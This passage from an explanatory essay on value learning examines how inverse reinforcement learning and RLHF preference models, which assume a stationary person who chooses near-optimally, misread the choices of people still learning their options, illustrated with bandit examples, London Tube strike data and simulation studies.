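# Learning Human Values from People Who Are Still Learning

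## What do value learning methods assume about the person?

Value learning means getting a machine to infer what people want from their behaviour, choices or ratings. Researchers took it up because people find it hard to write down what they want in a form that a machine can pursue. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) repeat the well-known example of scrambling an egg. Nobody can say quite what score a robot should maximise to do it, but most adults can show a machine how it is done. Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published use of the idea, in which engineers inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16–24%.

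Most value learning methods assume that a person knows what she likes and how her surroundings work, and that her mistakes are random. Many people don't fit these assumptions. A driver new to a city is still learning which roads are quick, and someone with a new film subscription may not yet know whether she enjoys thrillers. Their choices reflect what they have yet to learn as well as what they want, and a machine that watches them has to distinguish the two.

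A reward function assigns numerical scores to outcomes or actions to represent what a person wants. For a driver, it might subtract one point per minute on the road and add five for a view of the sea. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as turning left at a particular junction nine times out of ten. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and a program finds a good policy by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

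IRL learns the reward function instead of just copying the driver's policy because a copied policy is of little use once the road closes or the driver moves house, while a preference for short trips and sea views still applies. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wrote the first algorithms for IRL, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

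### Working backwards from choices

Behaviour on its own settles nothing about preferences. A woman who loses every game of chess to her six-year-old may be a poor player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. To choose between these readings, an observer (here, the machine that infers the reward function and does not itself act) needs an assumption about how wants turn into actions. It then runs that assumption in reverse. In the common Bayesian version, with R for a candidate reward function:

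P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

P(R) is how plausible the reward function seemed beforehand. P(behaviour | R) is the assumed link between preferences and behaviour, or how likely a person with those preferences would be to act this way. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, call this link a "planner", a map from reward functions to policies, and point out that the researcher picks its type before inference starts. The data then change the estimate of R but not the researcher's choice of planner.

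Three links dominate the literature. The standard form of each describes a stationary person, one who follows the same policy throughout the observation period.

#### Optimal choice

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Write Q(s, a) for the total reward a person can expect if she takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. The link is then a simple condition:

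in every situation s, π(s) is an action a that makes Q(s, a) as large as possible

Here π is the policy. Ng and Russell characterized the large set of reward functions under which a given policy passes this test. A reward function that gives zero to everything always passes, since every action then ties for best. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the available data could in principle single out the true reward function. As a rule of thumb, they suggested preferring a reward function that makes the observed policy much better than the alternatives.

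Because π has no time index, the same policy has to cover the first week of observation and the tenth, so it cannot represent a change of mind. The condition also makes no allowance for mistakes. If a driver takes the coast road on forty-nine mornings and the motorway on one, in the same conditions, the only reward functions that fit are those that rate the two roads as exactly equal.

#### Boltzmann-rational choice

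Nobody is that consistent, and the field soon moved to a link with room for error. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often, but not always:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), with the sum running over all available actions b

The name comes from a physics formula with the same form. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit their choices become optimal (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*).

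If the coast road is worth 1 to the driver and the motorway 0, then with β = 2 the probability that she takes the coast road is e² / (e² + 1), or about 7.39 / 8.39, which is 88%. With β = 1 it would be 73%, and with β = 5 more than 99%.

An observer has to work in the opposite direction, from choices to values. Say the observer sees the person take the coast road on 88 days out of 100. The natural logarithm of 88/12 is about 2, so β times the difference in value must be about 2. The record doesn't determine either number separately. If β is 1, the coast road is worth 2 points more than the motorway, and if β is 2, it is worth 1 point more. β therefore has to come from outside the record, and Ghosal and colleagues report that earlier work often left it at 1 or gave it one fixed value for every kind of feedback.

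Economists have used the same formula for decades but interpret it differently. In their interpretation, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person never makes mistakes. Her choices look random because the researcher cannot see small passing influences on her preferences, such as a headache or a wish to hear the end of a radio programme. Under either interpretation, the randomness has nothing to do with learning and is as large on the last day as on the first.

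Stationarity enters at the next step, when the observer combines many choices into one calculation. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), are unusually open about it. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise reward and is not, for example, taking random actions to explore. They also assume that the expert's policy does not vary with time or with anything the expert has done or seen earlier. That second assumption lets them multiply:

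P(behaviour | R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₖ | sₖ, R)

The likelihood is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices, so their order doesn't affect it. Suppose one driver takes the motorway for twelve days and then the coast road for eighty-eight, while another takes the motorway on twelve days scattered through the same hundred. Both get the same likelihood under every reward function. A neighbour would say that the first driver had discovered the coast road, but the formula has no term for that difference.

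Ramachandran and Amir allow that the expert may have learned the policy, but the learning must be over before the record begins. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that Boltzmann rationality models an inability to optimise perfectly, not learning or exploration.

Standard IRL does handle one kind of change over time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) lets the policy depend on the time step when a task has a deadline, and assumes a stationary policy only for tasks with no end. But a footballer who shoots from long range in the last minute is responding to the clock, as she would have planned to do at kick-off, and hasn't learned anything.

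#### Bradley–Terry comparisons

Developers of chatbots mostly learn preferences from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, and train the chatbot to score well. The RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as closely related to IRL, though the two communities often treat their work as separate. The usual link is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

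P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers and r is the reward function. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β set to 1. An answer that scores 2 points more than its rival should win 88% of the time, the same figure as for the coast road. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, most reward models have this formula at their core.

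*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the assumption that a single function r gives the right probability for every prompt and every pair of answers. The function doesn't depend on the date or the rater, and the data usually include neither. A typical record, as the textbook describes it, holds a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. A rater's first comparison, made while she was puzzling over the guidelines, therefore counts as much as her thousandth.

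People who work on RLHF know that this is a simplification. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* says that preferences drift during and after labelling, and lists this among the problems with preference data. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls the single reward function a strong assumption, chiefly because different raters want different things. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same fixed reward weights and the same β in its formulas for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

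### The question Russell asked in 1998

The problem did not require an expert when Russell introduced it to AI researchers in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). He asked for the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time. He also asked whether one could find the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning", a phrase that Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) quote when they return to the question in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*.

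Two years later Ng and Russell wrote about optimal behaviour, and most of the field followed. Giles and Chan say that the vast majority of IRL research assumes stationary agents, including research meant to relax the assumption of optimality. Abdel Sadek and colleagues find the same assumption in several papers about uncertain or systematically suboptimal people, where the person may be wrong but is wrong in the same way throughout. Both groups note exceptions, notably a 2019 paper by Jacq and colleagues on learning from a learner and one by Chan and colleagues on helping someone who is still exploring. Russell has since returned to the problem in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, written with three colleagues.

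Rawat and Rust note that IRL research has put most weight on training machines from expert demonstrations, probably because people wanted machines that perform tasks well. To train such a machine, it makes sense to find the best human performer and wait until she has finished practising. Experimenters can also make sure that participants know the task first. In the 2016 conference paper *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues gave every participant a practice round of finding the reward, then told them where it was before recording the behaviour they studied.

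In value learning more broadly, researchers cannot choose whose preferences to learn. The machine must learn the preferences of the person it is supposed to serve, who may be a beginner.

### Bandits and regret

Researchers need a setting that is simple enough to analyze mathematically but still gives a beginner something to learn if they want exact results about beginners. They usually use the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In it, a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and can learn their average payoffs only by trying them.

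Suppose a woman starts work in a new district with two cafés. On a scale from 0 to 1, her enjoyment of lunch would average 0.7 at the Anchor and 0.5 at the Bell, though individual lunches vary. She doesn't know these averages. Each day she picks a café, eats, and revises her opinion. In the version of the problem that Guo and colleagues study, the observer sees only which café she picked, not how much she enjoyed lunch.

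Regret measures what her learning costs her. It is the total payoff lost by not choosing the best option from the start:

regret after T rounds = Σ (gap between the best arm and arm i) × (number of times she chose arm i)

Using expected numbers of visits on the right-hand side gives expected regret. She loses 0.2 points on average each time she has lunch at the Bell, so she loses 2 points over ten lunches. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero over time. Despite the name, its total regret may keep rising forever, as long as it rises more slowly than the number of rounds. If her visits to the Bell grow as the square root of the number of days, then after 100 days she has gone there 10 times and lost 2 points, or 0.02 a day. After 10,000 days she has gone 100 times and lost 20 points, or 0.002 a day.

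A Boltzmann-rational colleague with β = 5 who has known both averages all along still eats at the Bell on 1 / (1 + e) of all days, or about 27%, because β times the gap is 1. He loses an average of 0.054 points a day, and this rate never falls because the formula keeps his chance of choosing the Bell fixed. By day 10,000 his total regret is about 538, against her 20, even though she started out knowing neither average. The two models of a person differ in kind, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention one way to bring them closer, which is to let β increase over time.

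They mainly do so by giving the person an estimate of the reward function that approaches the true one, R, as she gains experience. At time t, she chooses arm a with probability proportional to exp(β R̂ₜ(a)), where R̂ₜ is her current estimate. Unlike the three standard links, this model lets her estimate change over time, but it still treats R as fixed.

Calling someone "no-regret" still assumes a lot about them, because real people do give up on an option after one bad experience. If the woman has one bad lunch at the Anchor and never goes back, she loses 0.2 a day for the rest of her career, and her average regret never falls.

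Even a learner is stationary if one describes her situation fully enough. Rawat and Rust hint at this when they say that a proper treatment of learning by doing would include the person's beliefs in the description of her situation. Two people with the same beliefs about the cafés might then follow the same rule, and the rule needn't ever change. This suggests a way to model learners, but it doesn't justify the standard methods, which describe the situation using only what the observer can see and so leave out beliefs.

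### Four things a person may be learning

"Still learning" covers several conditions that call for different treatment.

A person may be learning facts about the world. A commuter new to a city takes a longer route because she doesn't know there is a bridge. She has wanted a short trip all along, so the detour is evidence about her knowledge of the roads. Similarly, the image labeler in Giles and Chan's example lacks information about the task because he at first misunderstands the instructions. Errors of this kind are the easiest for others to correct, since an assistant that knows about the bridge can mention it.

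Or she may be learning a skill. Someone guiding a robot arm by joystick for the first time knows where the cup should go but still knocks it over. Giles and Chan describe demonstrators who get faster and find better strategies as the recording goes on, so their early demonstrations are a poor guide to what they were trying to do.

A third possibility is that she is learning her own tastes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a viewer who samples a range of film genres before deciding that she likes thrillers best. She cannot look up her preferences, and neither can the recommendation system, which has to infer them from choices she makes to discover them.

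Finally, she may be learning what to value. A man joins a choir because he has moved to a new town and wants company. Three years later he skips the pub after rehearsal to practise the alto line at home. He now cares about singing the piece well whether or not anyone hears it, although he didn't join to find out whether he cared about that.

The observer's job is well defined when a person is learning facts, skills or their own tastes, because what the person values does not change. From the first day, the commuter wants a short trip, the operator wants an upright cup and the viewer enjoys thrillers. Only an estimate or an ability changes; in the notation above, R̂ₜ changes while R stays fixed. R may be hard to recover, but there is only one R to look for, and if the learning goes well, later behaviour is better evidence about it than earlier behaviour.

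Bandit models work best for describing how people learn their tastes. They leave out most of what goes into a skill, as well as how one action leads to the next situation. Giles and Chan criticize the earlier bandit work for the second omission, because the person in it learns about rewards but never about how the world responds.

It isn't clear that the choir singer's values stayed fixed. He may always have had it in him to love choral music and then found this out, which would make his case one of taste. Or the caring may be new, in which case a correct account of what he wanted in his first year would not include it. His attendance record could be the same either way. The same difficulty arises with everyday tastes. Many people dislike their first coffee and enjoy their fiftieth, and drinking the ones in between seems to have contributed to the change. The bandit model of Guo and colleagues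 rules out such changes by definition, since it draws each payoff independently of what the person chose before.

Some methods can learn values that change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses an algorithm that tracks a reward function as it jumps between forms, without being given the pattern of the jumps. The algorithm keeps its step size constant, so new behaviour continues to change the estimate. Such an algorithm could in principle follow the singer from wanting company to wanting to sing well. Better tracking would not answer the philosophical question of whether a machine acting for him in his first year should have served the man who wanted company or the man he was going to become.

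## How does a learner's behaviour get read as the wrong preference?

An engineer can run any of the standard methods on a beginner's choices and get a reward function out. The argument for distrusting the result goes like this:

1. The method infers a reward function by inverting an assumed link between preferences and choices.
2. The link describes a stationary person who chooses well apart from random slips, each independent of the last.
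3. A learner's mistakes depend on what has happened to her so far, and some of them cut off the experience that would correct them.
4. Independent slips don't produce mistakes of that kind.
5. So the observer accounts for the mistakes by changing its estimate of the reward function, which is the only thing it is free to change.

This is a case of misspecification, which means that people don't choose the way the observer assumes they do. The first two premises describe how the standard methods work, so the argument depends on what learners' mistakes are like and which kinds of mistakes random noise can reproduce.

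### Why some mistakes last

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) describes a learner's errors as "stateful and self-reinforcing", where "stateful" means that they depend on what came before. Organisation researchers call the self-reinforcing part the hot stove effect, which Denrell and March (2001) described in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. A person who underrates an option avoids it and so misses the experience that would correct her, whereas if she overrates it, she tries it again and finds out.

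A learner can come to undervalue an option even if she doesn't avoid it completely. In an example from *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), a learner tries an option twice. Its payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If her first two results average above zero, she tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. Her final average is −0.14 in expectation, and it is below zero about 59% of the time. This happens because a bad start makes up two of her three results, while a good start makes up only two of twelve and so has less effect on her final average.

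Denrell also shows that even among Bayesian learners, who allow for the size of their samples, most still end up with too low an estimate when payoffs and prior beliefs both follow a normal distribution. A minority overestimate by more, so the average estimate is correct. The bias fades for anyone who keeps sampling. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* similarly reports that many learners who follow the best possible strategy become too pessimistic, while very few become too optimistic. The paper gives the example of people who decide after a few early failures that they can't sing, and so never find out that they can.

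### Why independent noise can't stand in for them

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but she takes route A four days running. An observer that uses the Boltzmann model and already knows how much she values each route still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because the model treats each morning's choice as independent of the earlier ones.

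If the observer doesn't know what she values, as in value learning, it can explain her four mornings on route A by assigning that route a higher reward. This immediately improves its predictions, but it has misread her mistake as a preference.

An observer that also estimates β can instead attribute odd behaviour to poor judgement. But that explanation only fits erratic behaviour, and someone who takes route A every day isn't choosing at random.

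Laidlaw and Dragan's model assumes that a person picks a whole policy, with better policies more likely, and then sticks to it. Past choices therefore help predict later ones, and the model can treat a month on route A as one mistake instead of twenty. This describes a settled bad habit well, but it doesn't explain how the person formed the habit or allow for them to drop it.

### A worked example

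Chan and colleagues prove one of their results using a bandit with one known arm and one unknown arm. A small version of this bandit shows how large the error can get.

Option K always pays 0.5, and the learner knows it. Option U pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, so it is better by 0.2 on average, but she doesn't know the probability. She starts from a uniform prior, meaning that she considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After some wins and losses on U, her estimate of its average payoff is

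(wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

The learner picks whichever option has the higher estimate and breaks ties towards U. So she tries U first and keeps choosing it until her losses outnumber her wins, then switches to K. Choosing K gives her no new information about U, so she never goes back. This is lock-in, where a learner settles permanently on a worse option because early experience led her to stop trying the better one.

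Call the chance of lock-in q. Her first try fails with probability 0.3, and then she leaves at once. With probability 0.7 it succeeds and she is one win ahead. To leave from there she must first lose that lead, which has probability q, and then fall behind from level, which has probability q again:

q = 0.3 + 0.7q²

The solutions are 1 and 3/7. U pays more often than not, so her lead tends to grow and she may never lose it. That rules out 1, so the answer is 3/7, or about 43%. Most learners who give up on U do so after a single try.

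Suppose she is one of them. Her first try of U yields nothing, and she picks K for the other 99 of her first 100 choices. A Boltzmann observer with β = 5 infers that K is better by ln(99)/5, or 0.92. The sign is wrong, and the size is impossible because U can't yield less than nothing, so K can't be better by more than 0.5. Changing β wouldn't help, because any positive value gives the same sign. More data wouldn't help either. If she has still tried U only once after 1,000 choices, the inferred gap is ln(999)/5, or 1.38.

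The observer infers the wrong preference because it assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational and knows the payoffs, which makes the learner's choices extremely unlikely under their true preference. The gap is 0.2, as it was between the two cafés, so such a person with β = 5 would again pick the worse option, K, 27% of the time. They would have a less than one in 10⁵⁴ chance of picking K 99 times in 100, while the learner has a 30% chance of doing so.

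An observer that models her learning can infer much more from the same record. Because it knows her rule, it can work out from her leaving U after one try that the try paid nothing. If it starts from the same uniform prior, one failure leaves a 25% probability that U pays more than half the time and is therefore better than K. That probability is still 25% after 100 or 1,000 choices, because after one failure she was certain to pick K however good U was.

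This observer still leans towards the wrong preference, because she had bad luck and it can't know more about U than she does. But it stays uncertain, so it would have a reason to suggest that she try U again. The Boltzmann observer would have no such reason, and an assistant that acted on that observer's conclusions could itself keep her locked in.

Lock-in isn't limited to the extreme case of a learner who never experiments. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved that learners who choose by how good each option currently looks get stuck on the worse one with positive probability. The result covers learners with standard Bayesian beliefs, learners who begin with some data on both options, and learners who are mildly optimistic about what they haven't tried much. More optimism makes getting stuck less likely, but no fixed amount removes the risk.

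### Four misreadings

The wrong inference takes different forms, depending on what the learner is doing.

#### Exploration read as liking

Chan and colleagues imagine a robot watching someone try out different desk arrangements. A robot that assumes she is choosing what she likes will infer that the arrangement she uses most is her favourite, but she may be using it most because she can't make up her mind about it.

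Some of a learner's choices will go against her own current opinion of which option is best. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* explains that a learner who has only her own experience to go on must sometimes pass over what has worked best so far, or she'll never discover that something else works better. According to *The sign of exploration during reward-based motor learning is not independent*, people don't seem to experiment independently from one attempt to the next, at least when they are learning movements, so an observer may be wrong to treat these experiments as independent noise.

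#### Lock-in read as dislike

In February 2014 a two-day strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) uses travel-card records from the weeks before and after the strike to identify 6,946 commuters who had made the same morning journey on all ten working days before it. Any standard method would infer from ten identical choices that these people preferred their usual journey to the alternatives.

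Some commuters had never tried the alternatives. On the last day of the data, a week after normal service resumed, the share making a different journey than before the strike was 5.4 percentage points higher among commuters who had changed their journey during the strike than among those who hadn't. Under other definitions of who had to experiment, the difference was between 1.2 and 2.8 points. The strike's effect was also stronger in areas where the Tube map distorts distances more, which suggests that people had kept to their old routes because they didn't know enough about the alternatives.

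Most commuters went back to their usual journey, though, and the ordinary reading may well be correct for them. But the records from before the strike don't distinguish them from the commuters who switched.

#### Lack of skill read as lack of desire

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement was 6.4 that they understood how to complete the task, but 1.9 that they had landed between the flags. An observer that assumes players know how the controls work would wrongly infer that someone who keeps crashing doesn't much mind crashing.

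The players in Reddy and colleagues' study seemed to underestimate gravity. When the researchers fitted a model of the physics that would have made the players' actions sensible, the result was a slower version of the game. In a separate simulation, users had false beliefs about how their actions worked, and a standard inverse reinforcement learning method failed to learn the right rewards from them until it was given an estimate of those beliefs. The researchers' approach assumes that beliefs don't change, so it suits a player who still finds the controls baffling after practice better than a first-time player, whose beliefs would still be changing.

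Missing information has the same effect as missing skill. In an essay on what goes wrong when IRL has the wrong model of a person, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café and finds it closed. An observer that assumes she knew the opening hours infers that she wanted a walk.

#### Improvement read as a change of taste

One commuter in the Tube data travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf every day before the strike. During the strike, the commuter tried starting from Elverson Road, on a light railway that was still running. Afterwards, they alternated between the two stations for a while and then settled on Elverson Road.

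An algorithm built to track changing preferences would record that this person's tastes changed in February. But Larcom and colleagues conclude that commuters like this one had wanted a better journey all along and hadn't found it. They think it unlikely that the strike simply created new habits, because habits usually take longer than two days to form and many commuters went on comparing routes before they settled on one.

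The difference matters for anyone giving advice, because a route planner that recommended the old journey in January was right at the time if the commuter's tastes later changed, but wrong if the commuter was still learning.

### Does the noise average out?

If a person knows what she wants and slips only at random, her mistakes cancel out over enough choices. Chan and colleagues show that if each choice is an independent draw, and she picks the best option most often, an observer can identify it just by counting. The chance of a wrong answer shrinks exponentially with the number of choices. The Boltzmann-rational person in the worked example picks U 73% of the time, so after 50 choices the chance that K is level or ahead in the count is below 0.4%.

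Averaging also works for a learner whose estimates approach the true values while her options stay the same. Her early mistakes then make up a smaller and smaller share of the record, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the error shrinks accordingly for one type of learner. The woman who gave up on U doesn't meet this condition. Her estimate of U's average payoff is stuck at one third, and each new choice of K adds another mistake to the record.

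Perhaps the observer could average over people instead, since not everyone has bad luck. If many learners face K and U separately, 4/7 of them stay with U for good and 3/7 end up with K. An observer that pools their choices eventually infers that U is better by ln(4/3)/5, or about 0.06, which has the right sign but is well short of 0.2.

But if U's chance of paying is 0.6 instead of 0.7, two thirds of the learners abandon it, even though it is better than K by 0.1. The pooled observer then concludes that K is better by 0.14. Whenever U's chance of paying is between one half and two thirds, most learners end up on the worse option, and adding more learners makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer. The learners' errors don't cancel out because they are mostly in the same direction, as the hot stove effect predicts.

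### Can the observer discard the early data?

If beginners make misleading choices, the observer could also discard the early part of the record and keep only what the person does once her choices have settled.

This works under the same two conditions. If the learner converges on the truth and the setting stays the same, she knows what she is doing by the time she makes her later choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer of a no-regret learner can discard everything except her latest choice and still do almost as well as she does. But the observer learns only which option she likes best, not how much more she likes it than the others.

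With lock-in, discarding early data makes the error worse. If the first choice is removed from the record of the woman who abandoned U, the remaining 99 choices are all K, and K's lead under the Boltzmann formula rises from 0.92 to infinity. The discarded choice was the only sign that she had ever tried U, and the observer that models her learning needs it to work out what happened.

So "converged" has to mean that her estimates have come close to the truth, not just that her behaviour has stopped changing. A learner who has given up on the best option can look as settled as one who has found it, and the Tube commuters looked completely settled.

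The other condition fails whenever the options change. A commuter who knows her city perfectly becomes a beginner again when a new line opens, and old data contains no information about how she'll like it. Some choices, such as buying a house, also come up too rarely for most people to get past the early stage.

### When the options are new to everyone

If one person is still learning, an observer can sometimes look to others who have finished, but with a new product or technology there may be nobody who has. People do share what they find, so we might expect them to reach the truth soon as a group.

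Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, studied a case that ought to help a crowd learn. People arrive one after another, and each sees the full results of everyone before them. Each then makes a short run of choices, so experimenting early can be worthwhile for the sake of the later ones. One of their examples is a person who asks an AI system for several versions of a CV and keeps the best.

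In the main model, people choose between two options of unknown quality. Each try has a small cost, and people can stop whenever they like. For any fixed length of run, there is some chance that the crowd permanently abandons the better option after a limited number of tries. Everyone explores a little for their own benefit, but once the shared record looks bad enough, nobody has a reason to try that option again.

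One exception is when each option gives the same reward every time, and each person makes two tries and keeps the better result. The first person then tries both options, and everybody learns which is better. Banihashem and colleagues also list earlier work in which choosing whatever looks best turns out well. This can happen when people's circumstances differ enough that they try different things anyway, or when many options are nearly as good as the best.

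A shared mistake is harder for an observer to spot than a private one. If a million customers each choose once between K and U, all reading the same reviews and following the learner's rule, there is a 0.3 probability that the first customer gets nothing from U and the other 999,999 buy K. The Boltzmann observer then infers that K is better by 2.76 because almost everyone chose it, even though only one customer has tried U.

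### Why good predictions don't settle it

Engineers usually check a model by seeing how well it predicts. The mistaken observer would pass this check, because its predictions have improved even as its estimate of the learner's preferences has got worse. After 1,000 choices, it correctly predicts, with 99.9% probability, that she will pick K next.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her plan could reach 100%, but a few small errors in the details would drop it below 99%. A test of accuracy would then favour the model that is badly wrong about her values.

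They also simulated Alice, who has nine days to write a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. One observer assumed that she planned optimally apart from random noise of unknown size. After six days of watching her relax, it was very confident that she didn't care enough about the paper for it to be worth the tedium. When she finally wrote it, the observer attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A second observer allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the present, as procrastinators do, and it never became confident that she didn't care. Alice isn't a learner, but the error again comes from a pattern in behaviour that the assumed link can't represent.

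Such errors can show up when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts that she'll ignore it. Likewise, telling the woman who gave up on U that it pays seven times in ten could separate two models that even a thousand ordinary choices can't. The Boltzmann observer predicts that she'll stay with K, because it assumes she already knew this, while the observer that models her learning predicts that she'll switch.

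Steinhardt and Evans argue that even this kind of test has limits. They describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts what he would do in a wide range of situations, including ones that never arise. They still think the theory may be false, and that an AI system helping Bob shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. People judge such cases from what they know about addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone could easily write that knowledge into a model as a formal assumption.

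## How large is the error when learning is ignored?

The lock-in example shows that the error can be large, but it covers only one learning rule and one unlucky start. To measure the usual size of the error, researchers need learners whose true preferences they already know. Two groups have simulated such learners. Separate theoretical work covers how far an inferred reward function can be from the true one when the assumed model of the person is wrong in any way.

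### Five choices among four arms

Chan and colleagues gave simulated learners a bandit with four arms. Each arm paid 1 with its own fixed probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and otherwise paid nothing. An observer saw a learner's first five choices but none of the payoffs, and then estimated the probabilities. One version of the observer used the learner's actual rule. The other assumed the learner was noisily optimal, meaning that it knew the probabilities and picked the best arm except for an occasional random choice.

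The researchers scored each observer by the log-density of the true probabilities, which is the logarithm of how much belief the observer places on the right answer. Before seeing any choices, an observer spreads its belief evenly, with a density of 1 everywhere, so it scores 0. An observer that correctly rules out half the possibilities doubles the density on the truth and scores ln 2, or 0.69. A negative score means the observer would have done better to ignore the choices.

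| How the learner chose | Observer knows the rule | Observer assumes noisy optimality |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy: the arm with the best average so far, with occasional random picks | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift: repeat an arm that just paid, otherwise switch | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling: pick each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit: favour arms that might be very good, with some noise | 0.03 | −0.30 |
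| Gittins index: the ideal strategy for someone who discounts later rewards | 0.94 | 0.20 |

The wrong model scored lower than the right one for all five rules, and for three of them it left the observer worse off than when it started. With the ε-greedy learner, the right model raised the density on the truth to about 1.6 times its starting level, while the wrong model reduced it to 0.8 times.

For Thompson sampling and the upper credible limit, even the right model scored barely above zero, so five choices contained almost no information about the payoffs. The noisily optimal model, which wrongly assumed that these learners knew the payoffs, did badly because it drew conclusions from their choices anyway. When the person did know the payoffs, this model scored 1.55, and an observer that trusts it should expect about that score from any five choices. When the person was still learning, it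 scored between −0.30 and 0.20.

Other kinds of irrational behaviour show a similar pattern. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that an observer who wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality made far larger errors than one who knew how the person was irrational. In one example, a person heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. The observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the better one.

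### Watching a learner for longer

Giles and Chan gave an observer a longer record than five choices: 181 attempts at a task on a 5 × 5 grid. Two of the squares each held a reward of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, which made 25 possible reward functions, and the observer initially gave each function a probability of 4%. The learner sometimes slipped and moved at right angles to the direction it had chosen.

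The learner began with every estimate at zero and revised its estimates after each attempt. It chose its moves by the Boltzmann formula with β = 2, and it differed from the person the standard method assumes only in using its current estimates in place of the true values.

Ignoring learning ruined the inference. Over 150 runs, an observer that treated the learner as stationary ended with an average belief of just over 4% in the true reward function. Treating an expert as a learner worked about as badly. The low average could mean either that the observer stayed undecided or that it became certain of a wrong answer in nearly every run. The second seems more likely because the calculation multiplies the evidence from all 181 attempts.

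The earliest attempts misled the stationary observer most. When Giles and Chan scored each attempt on its own, this observer did better on later ones, as the learner came closer to behaving like an expert. They see this as a reason to let people practise before recording them. The observer that had watched from the start still hadn't recovered from the early attempts by the end.

Giles and Chan also tested an observer that knew the person was learning but assumed the wrong value for a parameter, λ. This parameter sets how much a learner relies on the rewards that followed a move (λ = 1) or on its own running estimate of what would follow (λ = 0). When the learner's λ was 0.5, an observer that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%. Only observers with the most extreme mismatches did about as badly as one that ignored learning.

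So knowing that the learner was learning mattered much more than knowing this detail of how. The test was lenient, though, because the observer still had the right β, starting estimates and formula for revising them. Chan and colleagues swapped entire learning rules when they tested assistance, and a wrong rule often made the learner worse off.

All these learners are computer programs. Giles and Chan explain that they used simulations because scoring an inference requires knowing the person's true reward function and how she learns, and nobody knows either for a real person. Their figures therefore compare observers in very small tasks, under learning rules the researchers chose, and don't estimate how wrong a route planner would be about a new driver. A real driver has maps and experience of other cities, so her early choices may mislead an observer less than those of a program that starts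 from zero. But she may also forget what she has learned or change how she learns partway through, which none of these programs do.

### Small mistakes that can do large damage

Theorists have asked more generally, without assuming any particular learning rule, whether a small error in the assumed link between preferences and choices causes only a small error in the inferred reward function.

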